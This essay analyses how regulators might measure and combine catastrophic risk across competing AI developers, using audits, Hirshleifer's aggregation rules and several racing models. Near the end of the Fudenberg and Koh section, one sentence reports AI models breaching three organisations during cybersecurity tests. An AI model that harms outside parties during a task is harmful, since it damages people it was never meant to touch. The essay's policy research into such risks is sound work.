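The model also leaves out an important benefit of information. A developer that doesn't know what its AI system can do will find it harder to make the system safe, so keeping developers ignorant would be dangerous even if it made them race less.

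Publishing an industry-wide measure can therefore change welfare, even if the measure was accurate when the regulator collected it. A total can also reveal more than the regulator intends. If a market has only two developers and the regulator announces that their total compute is 100, a developer with 55 learns that its rival has 45. With more developers, each learns only its rivals' combined compute.

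A regulator can avoid some of this by collecting information without publishing it. Illinois exempts incident reports and developers' assessments of internal-use risks from public-records requests. From 2029, it will publish anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

### Spending plus sampled audits

A regulator might be able to rely on total safety spending if it also audited a random sample of the projects funded by that spending. In the three-developer example, the regulator needs to know only the average quality of a dollar of safety spending, not each developer's quality. Multiplying that average by total spending gives the sum of a_i s_i, which determines the chance of catastrophe.

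The regulator would have to sample dollars rather than developers. If it picked developers at random, it would expect an average quality of 0.053 no matter who spent the most, and would calculate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in every row of the first table. If it picked dollars at random, it would expect an average of about 0.077 when the best developer spent 20 and 0.032 when the worst did.

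An audit of 25 projects chosen this way would usually be enough to tell the two markets apart. The regulator's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would usually fall between about 7 and 15 percent for the safer market and between 26 and 58 percent for the more dangerous one.

Sampled audits would also partly answer Holmstrom and Milgrom's objection, since a regulator can reward visible work more safely if it can also measure some of the hidden work. But the penalties would have to allow for unchecked projects. If auditors checked one project in ten and always noticed relabelling, the fine would have to be more than ten times what the developer saved, so a $1 million fine would deter only relabelling that saved less than $100,000.

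All this assumes that auditors can score quality accurately. They could probably recognise capability research that had been labelled as safety work, but it is much harder to judge how much a genuine safety project reduces the risk of catastrophe. If auditors overrated every project by half, the regulator would calculate a 3 percent chance of catastrophe for the safer market when the true figure was 10 percent, and auditing more projects wouldn't correct the error.

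The regulator could test the method by having two teams score the same projects independently. If their scores differed widely, at least one team would be measuring quality badly. If the scores were similar, the regulator could check whether they predicted how often safeguards failed in use and whether outsiders could reproduce the developers' results. For one year, it could also inspect every project and see whether the sample would have led to the same verdict. These tests would work better for fraud and other frequent harms than for catastrophes, where there would be no outcomes to check the scores against.

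Illinois's audits could provide some of this data from 2028 if auditors scored both compliance and how well safety measures worked. Burnat and Davidson predict that more independent access will lead developers to do more real mitigation and will narrow the gap between the results they report and those outsiders measure. Comparing audited developers with unaudited ones could be misleading, because the law targets large developers, whose models may be more dangerous to begin with. A fairer test would assign extra audits at random among the developers the law already covers.

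## How risks from separate developers combine

Even if auditors could measure each developer's risk perfectly, the regulator would still have to combine those risks into one figure for the industry. The last section's example added up the developers' safety work. Whether adding is right depends on how a catastrophe would happen.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for how separate efforts produce something everyone shares. The result depends only on the total contribution under the sum rule, the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and the largest under the best-shot rule. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* (Brooks) retells Hirshleifer's example of the weakest-link rule, a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest one. The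 best-shot rule applies when many people search for something that only one of them has to find.

The same choice arises when a regulator combines probabilities. Suppose that in one market, three developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In a second market, two developers have no chance of causing one and the third has a 6 percent chance.

| Who can cause or prevent the catastrophe | Risks of 2%, 2%, 2% | Risks of 0%, 0%, 6% | Sufficient measure |
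|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer, independently of the others | 5.9% | 6% | Sum of the risks, nearly |
| Only the most dangerous developer matters | 2% | 6% | Highest risk |
| Only the safest developer matters | 2% | 0% | Lowest risk |
| Only the winner of a race, with equal chances of winning | 2% | 2% | Average risk |

In the first row, the chance that all three developers avoid a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1 percent. The combined risk is therefore 5.9 percent, which is close to the sum of 6 percent because each risk is small. The sum is less accurate for larger risks. Three risks of 20 percent add up to 60 percent but combine to 49 percent, while a single risk of 60 percent stays at 60. If the regulator adds each developer's cumulative hazard, which is −ln(1 − p) for a probability p, the total determines the combined risk exactly, however large the risks are.

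Trout takes the additive view when he argues that more developers make a catastrophic error more likely, but this requires their errors to be at least partly separate. If all three developers' models share one hidden flaw, and a catastrophe happens only if that flaw is dangerous, their individual risks of 2 percent combine to 2 percent rather than 6. In general, when any developer can cause a catastrophe, the combined chance is at least the highest individual risk and at most the sum. If half of each developer's 2 percent came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the combined chance would be about 4 percent.

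Hirshleifer's formula for such mixed cases ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. As Hirshleifer (1985) explains in a correction to the paper, equal weights give the sum, while putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the weakest-link case. With any weights in between, a regulator needs to know the ranked contributions as well as their total.

### Who does the safety work

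The rule also affects how much safety work developers do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. Each person weighs extra effort against what they would lose if the system failed.

Suppose x units of safety work reduce the chance of failure to e^(−x), and each unit costs 1. Developer A would lose 10 from a failure and developer B would lose 5. A therefore wants to keep working until the chance of failure is 10 percent, and B until it is 20 percent.

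| | A's safety work | B's safety work | Chance of failure | Best chance for A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.3 | 0 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Weakest link | 1.6 | 1.6 | 20% | 13.3% |

Under the sum rule, B leaves all the work to A. A regulator that persuaded B to care slightly more about failure would change nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, A has no reason to do more than B, so persuading A would change nothing. (The developers could also both do less than 1.6, since neither gains by working harder alone, but Varian expects them to settle on the equilibrium that is better for both.)

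Adding developers also has opposite effects under the two rules. If the cost of safety work varies between developers, a new one may have the lowest cost, which helps under the sum rule, or the highest, which hurts under the weakest-link rule.

Varian also finds that the two rules call for different laws. Under the sum rule, a court can make the developer whose safety work costs least liable for the others' losses. Under the weakest-link rule, every developer has to do its part, but a developer that expects full compensation for any failure has no reason to take care. The court should instead set a standard of care and hold liable only the developers that fall below it. Sandler (2006) likewise finds that the right policy for military alliances, counter-terrorism and curbing the spread of weapons can depend greatly on which rule applies.

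Hirshleifer argues that people do too little under all three rules, but that the shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule, where everyone knows that one slacker can ruin the result. He suggests this is why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. Varian's version with identical people has no shortfall, though it ignores harm to outsiders.

Brooks objects that the weakest link doesn't always determine how safe everyone is. On a square island split diagonally between two owners, the more worried one could build a dyke around all of his own land. He would have to build along three sides instead of two, but his neighbour's low dyke would no longer matter. Similarly, a bank can protect itself against fraud committed with a careless developer's model. For harms like this, a measure based on the worst developer's safety level would overstate the danger to people who protect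 themselves. It is hard to see how anyone could protect themselves this way against a global catastrophe.

### One unknown threshold

In 1942, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Whether this was possible depended on physics that was the same for every country, however many bombs were built. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) uses this case to introduce a model in which all developers face the same unknown danger threshold.

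Each developer i chooses an activity level x_i, which measures how loosely it restrains its technology. A catastrophe happens if anyone's x_i reaches the threshold. If F(x) is the chance that the threshold is x or lower, the chance of catastrophe is F of the highest activity level, and nothing that the more careful developers do affects it. If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins a prize with probability

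x_i^α ÷ (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α),

where α measures how much looser restraints help. A catastrophe costs every developer 1, and winning is worth π_i to developer i.

A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can relax its restraints to match that rival and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. Therefore, in equilibrium, all developers choose the same activity level, even if some care much more about winning than others. The most reckless developer, the one with the highest π_i, determines how low that level can be, because if it would gain by going further, the others follow.

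The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium when F rises linearly and the most reckless developer values winning at 0.1, a tenth of its loss from a catastrophe. Loosening its restraints by 10 percent multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 1.3 when α is 3 and by 17 when α is 30.

| Developers | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
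| 6 | 4.3% | 37% |

These figures apply Polborn's condition that no developer gains by loosening its restraints by any amount. His shortcut formula accounts for only small changes and gives lower risks in some cases, such as 3.9 percent for six developers when α is 3.

The danger falls as developers are added, the opposite of what Trout's argument suggests. A developer with many rivals is less likely to win the prize by loosening its restraints slightly, but it would lose nearly as much in a catastrophe. Two developers are therefore the worst case, as long as no developer values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. Competition still undermines much of Hirshleifer's optimism, because it rewards the careless developer. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to choose the loosest possible restraints.

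The highest activity level among developers is enough to measure risk here. In equilibrium all developers have the same level, so a regulator could instead use the average or any one developer's level. This may not work if loosening restraints costs money, because less eager developers may then choose lower levels than the others.

Averages are less useful for predicting how risky the industry will become. Suppose three developers value winning at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.1, and α is 3. The chance of catastrophe is 6.1 percent, but it would be 2.6 percent if all three valued winning at the average, 0.04.

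### The leader's distance from safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that may race or hold back, the danger also depends on a single developer, the one in the lead. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety research can handle, and it rises steadily over time. There is no hazard while the leader is at or below this threshold. Beyond that, the hazard depends on how far the leader is above the threshold.

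Suppose the capability threshold for hazard is 3. Firms with capabilities of 5 and 1 face some hazard, while firms with capabilities of 3 and 3 face none, although the totals are equal. Today's hazard depends only on how far the leader's capability exceeds the threshold, so the follower could double its capability from 1 to 2 without changing the hazard.

Whether firms race depends on how much they gain from speed. Let g be the speed at which the safety threshold rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by a proportion α (unrelated to Polborn's α), and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a proportion β. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth, compared with both keeping pace with the threshold. A firm that slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α in profit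 growth.

These two numbers are the boundaries between the model's three regions. In one of the paper's illustrations, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race; lasting joint restraint is impossible |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or restraint is possible |
| Above 1 | Restraint is possible; racing in all circumstances is not |

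In the middle region, both firms would generally be better off holding back, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In the illustration, a leader that waits for a rival that will never slow down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. Restraint works if the follower races only until it catches up, after which both firms advance at the same speed as safety research. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would rather race forever than wait.

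A firm can build a lead in secret during the lag before it releases a new model. With the numbers above, this lag matters only in the middle region, where the constant hazard beyond the threshold is between 0.5 and 1. Restraint is never an equilibrium below that region and always is above it, however long the lag. At a hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula implies that restraint survives a lag of up to 0.61 units of time, slightly less than the time two racing firms take to double their profits. At 0.6, it survives a lag of at most 0.09.

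So even if the leader's distance from safety is enough to measure today's risk, a regulator also needs to know the lag to predict whether restraint will last. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding evaluators in the companies could shorten the lag. In this version of their model, a capability creates danger only after release. Real AI models can do harm before then, as Anthropic's did when they breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

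### Why developers race when every developer adds hazard

Gan's racing model is closer to the sum rule, because the industry's cumulative hazard is the average of the hazards from each developer's own research. A racing developer requires an 8.3-point cut in hazard to delay another month, and Gan splits this cut into three parts.

Getting its profits a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent to a developer, and the better odds of winning the commercial prize are worth another 2.5 percent. Because the developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, it will wait the month only if doing so cuts the hazard by at least three times the sum of these gains, or 8.25 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of that total, hazard borne by others for 0.50, and the contest for leadership for 7.5.

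| Reasons for racing | Required cut in hazard | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and the contest | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and hazard borne by others | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting only | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Much of the contest's large effect comes from how it multiplies with the hazard that falls on others. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between a 75 and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, but removing it after that hazard closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Which of the two forces matters more therefore depends on the chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is unknown.

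### When average research is enough

The average share of compute that developers put into capability research isn't enough to measure risk while they keep their findings private. If all three developers put in 25 percent, Gan's figures give a 66 percent chance of catastrophe. If one puts in 75 percent and the other two almost nothing, the average is the same but the chance is about 43 percent, because adding research to a developer that already does a lot raises its hazard less than adding it to one that does very little.

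The average is enough in Gan's ideal case, where every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. All developers then work from the same frontier, which advances at a rate that depends only on their average research input. In equilibrium, that average falls to the 0.06 percent in the last row of the table, but the model doesn't determine who contributes it. One developer could do three times the average and the others nothing. If developers have equal amounts of compute, a regulator would need to know only the industry's total research compute.

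The three shortcomings of real publication weaken this result. Delays give the discoverer a head start and private research stays out of the shared frontier, so the regulator again needs to know which developer has which capability findings. The model also leaves out the foreign rivals who can read what developers publish. Monitoring how much compute developers spend on safety wouldn't solve these problems, because it doesn't make capability findings public.

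### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three developers slows down and its rivals respond as they like.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
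| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even the most extreme restraint achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule would. Most of the improvement is direct, since the chance would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals stayed at 50. The rivals also slow down in these cases, but if the prize were smaller compared with what a developer is worth without it, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

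Restraint is worth even less if the risk depends only on the most reckless developer. In Polborn's model, if one developer tightens its restraints and its rivals don't, the chance of catastrophe stays the same and that developer is less likely to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint by the follower doesn't affect the current hazard, but if the leader pauses, the frontier stops advancing until the follower catches up.

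### Evidence on which rule holds

Researchers have barely studied whether AI developers' failures are related. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge when many AI agents interact. None of the several large safety efforts it describes focuses on failures that affect many agents at once. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviews papers that connect separate fields of AI research and finds only six on the safety of many AI systems together. Individual firms have little reason to pay for such research because everyone benefits from it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers might pay for it, as they did when they pushed carmakers to adopt automatic braking.

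Researchers could test whether developers' safeguards share weaknesses by trying the same attacks on all of them. Suppose three developers' safeguards each fail against 10 percent of attacks. If the failures are independent, at least one developer will fail against 27 percent of attacks, and all three will fail against 0.1 percent. If all three fail against the same attacks, both figures will be 10 percent. Results close to independence would support adding up the developers' risks, while results close to complete overlap would support using the highest one.

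A regulator could also watch what happens when slower developers reach a capability level that the leader passed without trouble. If the danger comes from one threshold that everyone shares, the slower developers should have few serious incidents at that level. If each developer makes its own mistakes, they should have new incidents there. To test Fudenberg and Koh's rule, the regulator would need to check whether near misses become more frequent as the leader moves further ahead of what safety researchers can handle, and whether the slower developers' progress affects that frequency.

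For Gan's publication result, the regulator would need to know how long rivals take to use a published finding and how much capability research never gets published. It could also compare rivals' research shares before and after one developer slows down, though it would have to rule out other causes of any change, such as a chip shortage.

All of these tests rely on failures frequent enough to count. Developers might share a weakness to ordinary attacks but cause catastrophes in unrelated ways, or the other way round. A regulator that can't tell which rule applies could report both the highest individual risk and the sum, since the combined risk must lie between them if any one developer can cause a catastrophe on its own. For three developers at 2 percent each, that range is 2 to 6 percent. But to calculate the highest risk, the regulator needs an estimate for each developer.
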